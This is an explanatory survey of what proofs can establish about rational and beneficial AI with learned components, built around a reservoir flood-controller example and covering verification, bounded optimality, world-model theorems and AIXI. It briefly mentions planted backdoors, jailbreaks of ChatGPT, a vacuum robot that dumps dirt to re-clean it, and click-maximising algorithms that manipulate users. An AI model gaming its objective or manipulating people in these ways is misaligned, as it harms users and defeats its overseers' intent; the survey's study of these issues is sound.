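# Provably Rational and Provably Beneficial AI Agents: What a Proof Can Establish When Parts of the System Are Learned

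## What a guarantee of rational or beneficial behaviour consists of

Research on provably rational and provably beneficial AI aims to prove mathematically that an AI system will make good decisions or serve people. It draws on decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, and on formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with specifying exactly what a system must do and proving that it does so. A guarantee is a theorem that a system, as modelled, has a stated property if stated premises hold.

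Engineers already have guarantees of this kind for some ordinary software. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) point to seL4, the core of a general-purpose operating system, which its developers checked mathematically against a formal description of correct behaviour. Programmers wrote seL4 line by line, but the most important part of a modern AI system is usually a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. Most learned components today are neural networks. The difficulty for the field is working out how much a proof about the written parts can establish when the system's behaviour depends on the learned ones.

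### Why tests alone do not satisfy everyone

Developers normally test an AI system by running it on many inputs and asking red-teamers, people who hunt for failures, to make it misbehave. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, agree that this finds real faults but argue that it gives no rigorous guarantee, since red-teamers may miss some. ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could even plant a backdoor, bad behaviour set off by a hidden trigger, that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

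Testing can still provide an estimate of the failure rate. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous car drives a million miles and the test driver never has to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles in the same operating conditions. This is slightly optimistic, because a car that fails on average once per million miles would have about a 37% chance of completing a million miles without failing. At 95% confidence, the test excludes only rates above roughly three per million miles. The estimate also stops applying when conditions change. For instance, human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

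A theorem covers every case that satisfies its premises, including cases that no tester thought of. For example, we can prove that the square of every odd number is odd without testing any odd numbers. But a theorem gives no information about cases outside its premises, and people still have to check, usually by observation and testing, whether the premises are true.

Dalrymple and colleagues also appeal to the history of bridges. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for the value of theory but weaker evidence for the value of proof, because bridge engineers calculate loads from well-tested physics and add a safety margin rather than proving a theorem about the finished bridge.

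### A flood controller, and the terms it needs

For example, suppose a reservoir lies above a town. Each evening, a learned forecaster, trained on past weather and river levels, gives the probability p of a flood. A written rule then decides whether to hold the water or release it. Holding it leads to a loss of 100 if the flood comes and no loss otherwise. Releasing it leads to a loss of 10 either way.

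Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has done much of the work in this area. His paper *If We Succeed* (2022) defines an agent as an entity that perceives and acts, which includes thermostats and corporations. The flood controller is an agent because it receives readings and moves a gate. Its policy is the mapping from everything it has observed to what it does, however the machine computes that mapping. Its agent program is the code and parameters that compute the policy on a given machine. The one-line rule and the forecaster's learned parameters are both part of the agent program, so a theorem about the rule covers only part of the program.

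A policy is different from the program that produces it. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* defines a policy as a function f from the history of observations to an action, and uses Agent(l, M) for the policy that results when program l runs on machine M. Two programs can produce the same policy. One program can also produce different policies on a fast machine and a slow one, because its actions arrive later on the slow machine. In the paper's chess example, a program that searches every line of play to the end of the game can pick the best move, but its policy is terrible under a tournament clock because it will lose on time.

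The controller chooses between actions by comparing their expected utility, which is the average value of an action's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If we measure losses instead of values, holding has an expected loss of 100 × p and releasing has a loss of 10. The written rule follows from this comparison, because releasing has the smaller expected loss exactly when p exceeds 0.1.

The probability should change with the evidence. A prior is the probability a system assigns to a hypothesis before considering the data, and a posterior is the probability it assigns afterwards. Suppose floods follow 4% of evenings in this season, and an upstream gauge reads high before 80% of floods and on 10% of the other evenings. Out of 1,000 evenings, 40 come before a flood, and 32 of those have a high reading. Of the remaining 960, 96 also have a high reading. The posterior after a high reading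 is therefore 32/128, or 0.25. This increase from the prior of 0.04 means the system should release the water instead of holding it.

### The four pieces

A verification theorem, in the general form given by Russell and colleagues, states that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes a verification tool that takes as input a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ. The tool outputs "yes" or "no", and a "no" typically comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which Φ fails. A guarantee therefore consists of a mathematical description of the system, a description of the environment, a property, and a derivation of the property from the two descriptions.

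All four are short for the flood rule. The system is one line of code that releases if p is greater than 0.1 and otherwise holds. The environment is whatever supplies p, and the only assumption is that p is between 0 and 1. The property is that the chosen action never has the higher expected cost, calculated with p. The derivation has two cases. If p is above 0.1, holding would cost more than 10 on average, and the code releases. If p is 0.1 or below, holding costs at most 10 on average, and the code holds.

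That proof is complete and covers infinitely many values of p, but it depends on its one assumption about the environment. When a calculation goes wrong, ordinary computer arithmetic can return a special value meaning "not a number", and testing whether that value is greater than 0.1 gives false. If the forecaster returned this value, the gate would stay shut.

Proving that p is right is a separate problem, and it is not obvious what "right" means. A single day's outcome, flood or no flood, cannot refute a forecast of 0.3. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that the word "right" conflates: the probability that a trained network outputs, the posterior that follows from a given prior and dataset, and the process in the world that generates the data. A network can approximate the posterior badly, and even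 a perfectly computed posterior can be far from the real frequency of floods if the data are few or the prior is poor. Suppose the forecaster outputs 0.05 on an evening when 0.4 would have been right. The theorem about the rule is still true, but following the rule means holding the water at an expected cost of 40, when releasing it would have cost 10.

Learned components make each of the first three pieces harder to supply. Seshia and colleagues observe that in traditional verification the engineer knows S precisely, because it is a circuit or a program in a language such as C. A neural network trained on millions of examples is hard to model even after training stops, and S keeps changing if training continues. Anyone with the file can read the network's parameters, but nobody has a description of what they do that is compact enough to reason from.

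The environment is also hard to model. A verifier can safely use a model E that allows more behaviour than the real world shows, since a theorem about the larger set of cases includes the real ones. This works for a device driver. In rush-hour traffic, however, it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, and a model that lets the other cars do almost anything produces too many spurious counterexamples to be useful. Similarly, if E allows a flood of any size after any forecast, no controller for the reservoir can provably keep the town dry.

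Seshia and colleagues ask what property one would specify for a module that tells humans apart from other objects, since nobody has a mathematical definition of what a human looks like to a camera. They advise specifying the whole system, for example by requiring a car to keep a minimum distance from any object, and leaving the learned part without an exact specification of its own. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) takes the same system-level view of a self-driving car that contains a vision network, but also raises the question of what anyone can assert about the network itself. The end-to-end property is far easier to write down, but proving it still requires an assertion about the network, because braking code cannot respond to a pedestrian whom the vision system has missed.

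Russell and colleagues name two ways a verified agent can fail to be beneficial even when the proof is correct. The assumption φ may be false in the real world, or the agent may satisfy ψ and still behave in ways that people find highly undesirable. They illustrate the second with an example from a standard textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner has the task of cleaning up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. It will dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. The requirement should have been about the cleanliness of the floor. A proof cannot straightforwardly reveal this kind of error, because "beneficial" has no separate formal definition to check ψ against.

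### Rational is not the same as beneficial

An agent is rational if its actions serve its own objective as well as possible, given its beliefs, which here means only the probabilities it works with. On the classical account, which Russell and Subramanian trace back to Aristotle, a perfectly rational agent maximises expected utility under its own beliefs, so it need not be omniscient. Their formal definition differs slightly because it uses the designer's probability distribution over possible environments. The perfectly rational policy is the one with the highest average utility under that distribution. To interpret a theorem about rational agents, a reader therefore needs to know whose probabilities it uses.

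Whether behaviour is "beneficial" depends on someone else's objective. In a set of lecture slides, Russell calls a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its own objectives, and beneficial to the extent that they can be expected to achieve ours.

Neither property implies the other, as the reservoir example shows. Suppose the operating company bears only 20 of the 100 in flood damage, the town bears the other 80, and the company designs the controller to minimise its own expected costs. Releasing water still costs the company 10, so the controller releases only when p exceeds 10/20, or 0.5. On an evening when p is correctly estimated at 0.3, it holds the water, because the company's expected flood damage is 6, less than the 10 it would cost to release. The expected damage to everyone together is 30. The controller is rational, but for any p between 0.1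 and 0.5 its decision is bad for the people downstream. If a relay sticks that same evening and opens the gate regardless of the calculation, the release is a mistake by the controller's own objective, even though it is what the town needed.

Better pursuit of the wrong objective can make things worse for people. Russell's example is social media. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that algorithms which select content to maximise clicks will learn to manipulate users so that their clicking becomes more predictable. The size of this effect on real platforms is an empirical question, and he says only that it may be contributing to polarisation, but the logical point does not depend on the size.

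A rational agent can also do harm if its objective is right but its beliefs are wrong. If the forecaster estimates p at 0.02 on the eve of a near-certain flood, it is still rational for a controller whose objective includes all 100 of the damage to hold the water. Russell's definition of "beneficial" refers to what actions "can be expected" to achieve but doesn't specify whose expectation counts. If it is the machine's own, this controller counts as beneficial even though the town floods. A useful guarantee of benefit has to specify the probabilities as well as the objective, and for a system with a learned forecaster, that again raises the question of whether p is right.

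Russell attaches conditions to the word "provably". In the essay that gave the programme its name, he claims that provably beneficial designs are possible "at least in simple cases", and even then "under certain reasonable (if not strictly true) assumptions".

### A short chronology

- 1995: Russell and Subramanian showed how to construct, for a simple class of machines, agents that are provably "bounded-optimal", meaning that no other program on the same machine would do better on average.
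- 2010s: Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, and in the conference slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, set the goal of a theorem that people are better off with the machine, using assistance games, in which the machine has to learn what a human wants.
- 2024: Dalrymple and colleagues grouped several research agendas under the name "guaranteed safe AI", which asks for a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that connects them to the AI system.
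- 2025: Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed, without equations, a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals.
- 2026: Bengio and colleagues followed with a formal argument that, under assumptions about training and about how rare dangerous predictors are, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous one.

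## A rational procedure and rational outputs are different things to prove

The word "rational" can describe what an agent does or how it comes to do it. Herbert Simon named these two meanings in his 1976 chapter *From substantive to procedural rationality*. Behaviour is substantively rational when it is appropriate for achieving given goals within given conditions and constraints. It is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. Economists had mostly meant the substantive kind and psychologists the procedural kind.

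Simon illustrates substantive rationality with the problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. The prices and requirements determine the right answer, and it doesn't matter how anyone finds it. The method matters much more for a problem like the travelling salesman's. He could in principle find the shortest round trip by listing every route, but 20 cities allow about 6 × 10^16 routes. Simon concludes that a theory of rationality for such problems has to be a theory of efficient procedures for finding good solutions, even if they aren't the best.

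More thought does not always lead to better behaviour. Simon describes experiments in which people predicted a random sequence that was 70% one symbol and 30% another. Most looked for a pattern and guessed the common symbol about 70% of the time, so they were right on 58% of trials (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Someone who always guessed the common symbol, without thinking, would have been right on 70%.

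A proof can address an agent's procedure or its behaviour. The theorem about the reservoir controller's one-line rule addresses the procedure, so it does not show that the controller operates the gate correctly.

### Actions, computations and programs

Russell and Subramanian list four properties that designers might try to prove about an agent. They differ in what they rank.

| Property | What it requires | What it ranks |
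|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | At every instant, act so as to maximise expected utility given the information so far | Actions |
| Calculative rationality | Eventually return the action that was best when deliberation began | Actions, however late they arrive |
| Metalevel rationality | For each decision, find the best combination of computations and resulting action | Sequences of computations |
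| Bounded optimality | Run the program that does best on the given machine | Programs |

Perfect rationality concerns only behaviour. Its formal version ranks each policy f by V(f, **E**), the policy's average utility over the designer's set **E** of possible environments. The ranking includes policies that no machine could compute in time.

Calculative rationality does not require an agent to act in time, which makes it achievable but not very useful. The chess program that finds the best move but loses on time is calculatively rational, and so would be a reservoir controller that needed two days to work out the best decision for tonight.

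Metalevel rationality accounts for the time spent thinking. It comes closest to Simon's procedural rationality because it is a standard for the deliberation itself. But choosing the best sequence of computations is another computation, which also takes time and is often harder than the original decision.

Bounded optimality avoids this regress by moving the choice from the agent to its designer. A bounded-optimal program is a program l that maximises V(l, M, **E**) among all the programs that the machine M can run. Such a program always exists if the machine is finite. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has 2^26 bits, so it can hold at most 2^(2^26) different programs, and at least one must have the highest score. This argument does not identify the best program, and Russell and Subramanian do not claim to know the best chess program for such a computer.

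Bounded optimality ranks programs by the value of their behaviour, not by the quality of their deliberation. V(l, M, **E**) is the value of the policy that program l produces on machine M, so two programs with the same behaviour get the same score. The program does not need to represent the utility function. If a lookup table scored higher than every program that deliberates, the table would be bounded-optimal. In Simon's terms, this is a substantive standard, applied only to behaviour that the machine can produce.

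### Four cases at the reservoir

Suppose the true probability of a flood tonight is 0.2, meaning that floods follow 20% of evenings like this one. Holding the water then has an expected cost of 20 and releasing it costs 10, so the controller should release. The sound rule releases when its forecast exceeds 0.1, so whether it releases tonight depends on the forecast. A fixed table that ignores the forecast may also either release or hold.

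| | Releases (expected cost 10) | Holds (expected cost 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound rule | Forecast of 0.2 | Forecast of 0.05 |
| Fixed table | Always releases | Always holds |

Procedure and output are both rational when the rule receives an accurate forecast and releases. Neither is rational when the table that always holds makes a bad decision without deliberating. In the other two cases, they differ. Given the inaccurate forecast of 0.05, the rule does what its proof guarantees, but its decision doubles the expected cost. The table that always releases makes the better decision without deliberating.

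It is debatable whether the procedure was sound when the forecast was 0.05. Simon argues that people who cannot predict the future cannot be substantively rational and can only adopt a rational procedure, including a rational procedure for forecasting. If 0.05 was the correct posterior given the readings the system had, the whole procedure was sound and the evidence was misleading. If a learned network calculated the posterior badly, only the written rule was sound.

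Simon's standard for outputs is stricter than the one in the table. He says that when prices are unpredictable, the substantively rational choice for a producer would be the quantity that suits the actual price. By that standard, releasing the water is a mistake on any evening when no flood comes, however likely a flood was. In theorems about decisions under uncertainty, a choice usually only has to have the lowest expected cost.

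The table that always releases looks good only because we judged it on one evening. In the earlier example's season, floods follow 4% of evenings, and the upstream gauge reads high before 80% of floods and on 10% of the other evenings. Over 1,000 evenings, always releasing costs 10,000 and always holding costs 4,000 on average. The rule, given the correct posterior, releases on the 128 evenings with a high reading and holds on the other 872, 8 of which are followed by a flood. Its total cost is 1,280 + 800 = 2,080.

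However, a table with two entries, "release if the gauge reads high" and "hold if it reads low", also costs 2,080. It has the same policy as the rule, so testing in this season cannot tell them apart. But if floods become rarer and follow only 1% of evenings, the posterior probability of a flood after a high reading falls to 8/107, or about 0.07. A controller that updates its forecast will then hold the water after a high reading, while the two-entry table will still release it. This is one reason to want a proof about the procedure even when the outputs look right.

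### Any policy is optimal for some utility function

So far we have known what the controller was supposed to minimise. If an observer has to infer the objective from the agent's behaviour, the claim "this agent is rational" is empty, and there is a short proof of this.

Any policy f that picks one action for every history of observations maximises expected utility for some utility function, in every environment and under every assignment of probabilities. One such function gives a history the value 1 if every action in it is the one f would have picked at that point, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows f always produces a history with value 1, the maximum, whatever the environment does.

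Requiring f to be the only optimal policy does not solve this problem. Any policy with a positive chance of departing from f has an expected utility below 1, so every optimal policy behaves just like f. If f chooses at random between several actions, we can let U be 1 whenever every action is one that f might have taken. Then f is still optimal, but other policies are too. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) includes a version of this result for Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and each step earns a reward.

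For example, a controller that opens the gate only on prime-numbered dates is rational if its objective is to open the gate on exactly those dates. The requirement to maximise expected utility does not rule out silly objectives like this one.

The claim becomes informative again if we restrict the utility function. Suppose utility depends only on flood damage, which lowers it by a positive amount D, and on released water, which lowers it by C. A controller releases water when the probability of a flood is 0.2 and holds it when the probability is 0.5. Releasing at 0.2 is optimal only if C is at most 0.2 × D, and holding at 0.5 is optimal only if C is at least 0.5 × D. No positive D satisfies both conditions, so this controller is irrational whatever the values of C and D.

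*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) considers the general case in which rewards are assigned to states of the environment. Choosing an action then amounts to preferring one lottery over states to another. Some sets of policies cannot be the set of optimal policies for any reward function, because they imply incoherent preferences over states. For example, an agent might prefer state A to state B in one place and B to A in another, even though the choice affects nothing else.

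Restricting utility to states blocks the trivial proof only if the state description is not too detailed. If the state includes a log of every movement of the gate, a function of states can reward opening the gate on prime dates, and the trivial proof works again. Somebody has to decide what the utility function may reasonably depend on, because that choice can't be derived mathematically.

The probabilities have to be fixed too. Suppose we know that the controller assigns a loss of 100 to a flood and 10 to a release, but not how likely it thinks a flood is. Keeping the gate shut is rational if it puts the probability at 0.1 or less, and opening the gate is rational if it puts the probability at 0.1 or more. The controller therefore cannot fail a test of one evening's behaviour unless the tester knows both its losses and its probabilities.

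### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem adds

People sometimes cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, from the 1940s, as proof that rational agents maximise expected utility. It is about preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with known probabilities. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
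- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a mixture of A with any C to the same mixture of B with C.

If an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a function u that assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has a higher expected value of u. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, like a temperature scale.

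Independence rules out some patterns of preference. Suppose a company prefers a certain loss of 10 to a 20% chance of losing 100. Then a coin toss is added, and the company loses nothing if the coin lands heads. Its options are now a 50% chance of losing 10 and a 10% chance of losing 100. If the company now prefers to risk the 100, it violates independence, and no function u fits both preferences. Many people would find this pattern understandable, which is why some philosophers and economists deny that rationality requires independence.

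The theorem does not remove the triviality problem, because it does not specify what counts as an outcome. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which examines when a goal can be expressed as a reward to maximise, considers preferences over distributions of observation-action histories. If outcomes are histories, an agent could always prefer the lottery that gives the higher chance that it followed policy f. Its preferences would satisfy all four axioms, and u would be the same 0-or-1 function as before.

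The theorem also doesn't establish anything about the agent's procedure. The function u summarizes the agent's preferences, and an agent can satisfy the axioms without containing u or calculating an expected value. The axioms also cover every possible lottery, while we can observe only the agent's choices among the options it actually faced.

Finally, the theorem takes the probabilities as given. A later theorem by Leonard Savage derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that beliefs inferred this way from an agent's behaviour may have no connection with anything the agent has learned. For example, we may be able to assign a world model and a utility function to a policy that acts purely at random, even though acting at random requires no learning about the world.

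### From competent behaviour to a world model

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from competence instead of coherence. They assume that an agent succeeds at many goals, and prove that its policy must then contain accurate information about its environment. The triviality argument does not apply, because an outsider sets the goals and the agent can fail at them.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state, and the transition probabilities do not change over time. We write P for the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. A goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. Each subgoal is to be reached now, at the next step or eventually. The goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

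The agent's policy takes a goal as an input and picks its actions without randomness. For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success has to be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ is a maximum failure rate relative to an ideal agent. Under these premises, anyone who can query the policy can calculate an estimate P̂ for every transition, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

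For a transition with P = 0.2, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 201, the error is at most 0.042. With a failure rate of 0.9, the bound rises to 0.126, so even an agent that usually fails must carry some information about the transition if it can pursue long enough goals.

The extraction method makes the agent bet. Suppose that holding the water when the reservoir is nearly full leads to an overflow with probability 0.2, and that we do not know this number. We let the agent choose between two goals through its first action. If it releases the water now, its goal is to have at most r overflows the next ten times it holds the water in a nearly full reservoir. If it holds the water now, its goal is to have more than r overflows on those ten occasions. The agent cannot influence how many of the ten holds end in an overflow, so its first action shows which goal it is more likely to meet.

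We then repeat the question with different values of r. The chance of at most one overflow in ten occasions is 0.38, so at r = 1 an ideal agent bets on more than one. The chance of at most two is 0.68, so at r = 2 it bets on at most two. The median number of overflows is therefore 2, which suggests a probability of about 2/10. More occasions give a finer estimate. The switch is less clear with a less competent agent. With a failure rate of 0.5, for example, the agent may bet either way at r = 1, because 0.38 is more than half of 0.62, the chance of more than one overflow.

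The proof requires the agent to be competent only at the goals used for these bets, not at every goal of depth n, but those goals must have several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal concerning only the next state while its policy reveals nothing useful about the transition probabilities. Such an agent may choose the action most likely to work without any record of how likely it is to work.

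The experiments used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on longer runs of experience could handle deeper goals, and the average error of the extracted model fell roughly as 1/√n. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, but the extraction still worked well on average. This is encouraging, although a deployed system would face far more than 20 states.

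Real policies often involve randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to random policies whose failure rate is below one half. The theorem needs a condition like this because an agent could toss a fair coin to choose its bet and then pursue that bet as well as possible. It would succeed half the time whatever P is. Since no agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, its failure rate would never be above one half, yet we could learn nothing about P from its bets. The paper also covers environments that the agent sees only partly, and requires generality only over choices between two sequences of subgoals.

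Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. In their sense, an agent contains a world model if its policy determines the transition probabilities, which is a claim about the information in the policy. A lookup table with a good entry for every goal and history would contain a world model, since we could find the switch points in its entries, even though no part of the table predicts anything. The theorem therefore does not show that the agent uses a model to plan, and they say so explicitly.

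The result is still stronger than the older "good regulator" theorem, which claims that any good controller of a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that the older theorem shows only that the controller's policy is deterministic. Such a policy could assign the same action to every state, so the table that always releases the water would count as a model of the river.

The result is of limited use to a safety engineer because it assumes that the agent is competent in the actual environment, which is close to what the engineer wanted to establish. An agent that put the overflow probability at 0.05 would bet on no overflows in ten, believing this 60% likely when the true chance is 11%. We would learn about its mistaken model from its bets, not about the real river. Richens and colleagues note that the method recovers this subjective model if we assume that the agent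 acts consistently with one, but that assumes part of what we wanted to prove.

The guarantee is also weakest for rare events. If P is 0.001, the error bound at depth 201 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.0033, more than three times P. An agent can therefore satisfy the premises without learning that a one-in-a-thousand disaster is possible.

### Measuring rationality in reinforcement-learning agents

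In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to high rewards. In *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Qian, Storkey and He (2026) try to measure how rational such agents are once they are in use. They start from the true value function Q*(s, a), which is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards.

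An action is perfectly rational if it has the highest Q* in the deployment environment. The "rational value loss" of any other action is how far its Q* falls below that of the perfectly rational action. The "expected rational value risk" is the sum of the expected losses over all the steps of a run. An empirical risk is the same sum averaged over training runs, using the training environment's Q*. The "rational risk gap" is the absolute difference between these two risks.

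Qian and colleagues call this a behavioural and objective perspective, and say they chose it partly because the training of modern systems is mostly a black box. In Simon's terms, they measure only substantive rationality. On the evening with a true flood probability of 0.2, the sound rule with a forecast of 0.05 has a value loss of 10, and the table that always releases has a loss of 0. The table is therefore perfectly rational by this measure on that evening.

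Their main theorem gives an upper bound on the gap, under assumptions about how smoothly values and state distributions vary. Part of the bound comes from distribution shift and has two terms. The first grows with the distance between the starting conditions in training and in use, multiplied by the run length H. The second grows with the distance between the transition probabilities in training and in use, multiplied by H², so doubling the run length quadruples this term. The rest of the bound comes from learning. It includes a measure of how flexible the class of value functions is, a sampling term that shrinks as the number of training runs grows, and a term for the change in the policy during training. This last term does not shrink, so the theorem does not guarantee a gap of zero even after unlimited training in an unchanged environment.

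The experiments used DQN, an algorithm in which a neural network estimates the value of each action, in two small standard simulations called Taxi and Cliff Walking. During training, the environment replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones, and during evaluation it did not. The gap grew as the rate of random replacement in training rose from 0% to 70%, as the theory suggests. With a rate of 10%, the researchers also tested L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters in the network. They averaged over five runs:

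| L2 strength | Gap in Taxi | Gap in Cliff Walking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 ± 22.9 | 206.7 ± 26.5 |
| 10^-3 | 15.1 ± 5.7 | 150.1 ± 18.1 |
| 10^-4 | 17.2 ± 5.7 | 204.5 ± 24.5 |
| 10^-5 | 27.0 ± 25.0 | 167.8 ± 12.8 |
| 10^-6 | 19.3 ± 6.8 | 206.7 ± 46.3 |
| 10^-7 | 16.2 ± 5.6 | 162.7 ± 16.8 |

Qian and colleagues describe the results as "in full agreement" with their hypotheses, which seems too strong for these numbers. The largest penalty gives the smallest gap in both simulations, but the smallest penalty, 10,000 times weaker, does almost as well. Two of the strengths in between barely change the gap in Cliff Walking. If regularisation helped by limiting the network's flexibility, we would expect a more orderly pattern, and five runs with this much spread cannot show whether it did.

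A small gap also doesn't guarantee a small risk, because an agent that acts equally badly in training and in use has a gap of zero. The gap shows how well performance in training predicts performance in use, but an engineer needs to know the training risk as well before calling the agent rational.

Calculating that training risk requires Q*, which is usually unknown, so Qian and colleagues offer a practical version that uses the agent's own learned estimate of the values. They add 2Hε to the bound, where ε is the largest error in that estimate. But in this version, an agent that always takes the action it rates highest has a measured loss of zero, however wrong its ratings are. The sound rule with its forecast of 0.05 would have zero measured loss while holding back the water. The measure is informative only if somebody can show that ε, the error of a learned component, is small.

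## Theorems about ideal and resource-limited decision makers

The reservoir controller needs a good forecaster. One idea is to give an agent every possible forecaster and have it favor those that best fit the evidence. Marcus Hutter defined such an agent mathematically in 2000. His agent, AIXI, considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

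### AIXI and its claims to optimality

At each step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. If the agent's lifetime is m steps, AIXI chooses

aₜ = argmax_{aₜ} Σ_{eₜ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} [rₜ + … + rₘ] · Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, so choosing U is like choosing a programming language. Each program q simulates an environment, taking the agent's actions as input and producing percepts as output. The last sum covers the programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far, followed by one possible future. A program of ℓ(q) bits has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so a program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. The term in square brackets is the total reward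 in that future. The alternating sums and maxima average over possible percepts, assuming that the agent acts as well as possible at every later step.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines AIXI more briefly, as a policy with the highest expected discounted reward in the universal mixture ξ = Σ w(ν) · ν, where w(ν) is the prior weight of environment ν.

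No computer can run AIXI, because no program computes its policy. Hutter still proved several things about it:

- AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.
- AIXI has the highest possible reward averaged over all environments with the weights w(ν). Shane Legg and Hutter later proposed this average as a measure of intelligence, so AIXI gets the top score by definition.
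- As AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value.

### The same agent with a bad prior

All of this depends on U, which determines the prior. The choice of U matters little for prediction alone. A predictor that weights programs as AIXI does, but takes no actions, makes a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence of bits, and changing U changes that limit only by a constant. Leike and Hutter prove that no similar result holds for AIXI.

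Their main construction is the "dogmatic prior", which can be built for any computable policy π, such as "never release the water". It uses an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from π. The prior combines this environment with ξ in the ratio 1 to ε. If ε is 0.1, this environment has a probability of 10/11 and ξ has 1/11.

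While the gate stays shut, both parts predict the same percepts, so no observation can change these probabilities. The agent believes that opening the gate will give a reward of 0 forever with probability 10/11, and at best a reward of 1 at every step with probability 1/11. The value of opening it is therefore at most 1/11, or about 0.091. As long as keeping the gate shut has an expected value above 0.1, it is the only optimal action, so the agent never opens the gate and never learns that the threat was empty.

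AIXI with a dogmatic prior is still AIXI, and Hutter's theorems still apply to it. In a task that rewards correct predictions of bits, such a prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin. Given a fixed version of the intelligence measure, we can choose a prior that brings AIXI's score as close as we like to the minimum. We can also choose a version of the measure on which a policy of doing nothing scores almost the maximum.

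An agent with a finite lifetime can also have an "indifference prior", under which every policy is optimal. The machine U scrambles the agent's actions with random bits before passing them to the simulated environment, so the percepts do not depend on the actions during the agent's lifetime.

The Pareto result holds for every policy. Suppose someone claims that policy B dominates policy A. There must be a first history after which they act differently. We can program an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that takes A's action and 0 forever to any other agent. A beats B in this environment, so B does not dominate A. The same argument works for any two policies, and Leike and Hutter conclude that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or subjective.

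Designers cannot yet rule out dogmatic priors by requiring a natural machine, because nobody has found a satisfactory definition of one. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind these priors are unnatural. One proposal is to require that U and some reference machine can each emulate the other with a short program, but this might not exclude dogmatic priors. With ε = 0.1, the dogmatic machine needs only 4 bits to emulate the ordinary one. In the other direction, apart from a fixed overhead, the program's length depends on how long it takes to describe ε and π, and "never release the water" has a short description. Somebody would also have to choose the reference machine.

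The problem remains even when the agent's computation is limited. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited time and program length, from taking any action.

More exploration does help. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent adds exploratory actions to a Bayesian agent, and its value converges on average to the best possible value in every computable environment, whatever the prior. But it has to try actions that are very likely, by its own estimate, to have bad or dangerous results. The standard is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation. If the agent destroys the dam, even the best policy from then on may achieve very little, so it is easy to match. Bayesian agents do become optimal without extra exploration in some environments where they can recover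 from every mistake and look far enough ahead, but an agent controlling a reservoir above a town can't recover from every mistake.

### When the true environment is not on the list

Realizability is the assumption that the system gives the true environment a prior probability above zero. This holds for AIXI in every computable environment, yet AIXI can still make bad decisions with the dogmatic prior, so realizability is not enough for good decisions. It is also hard to satisfy, since a forecaster's hypotheses are unlikely to include an exact description of a real river.

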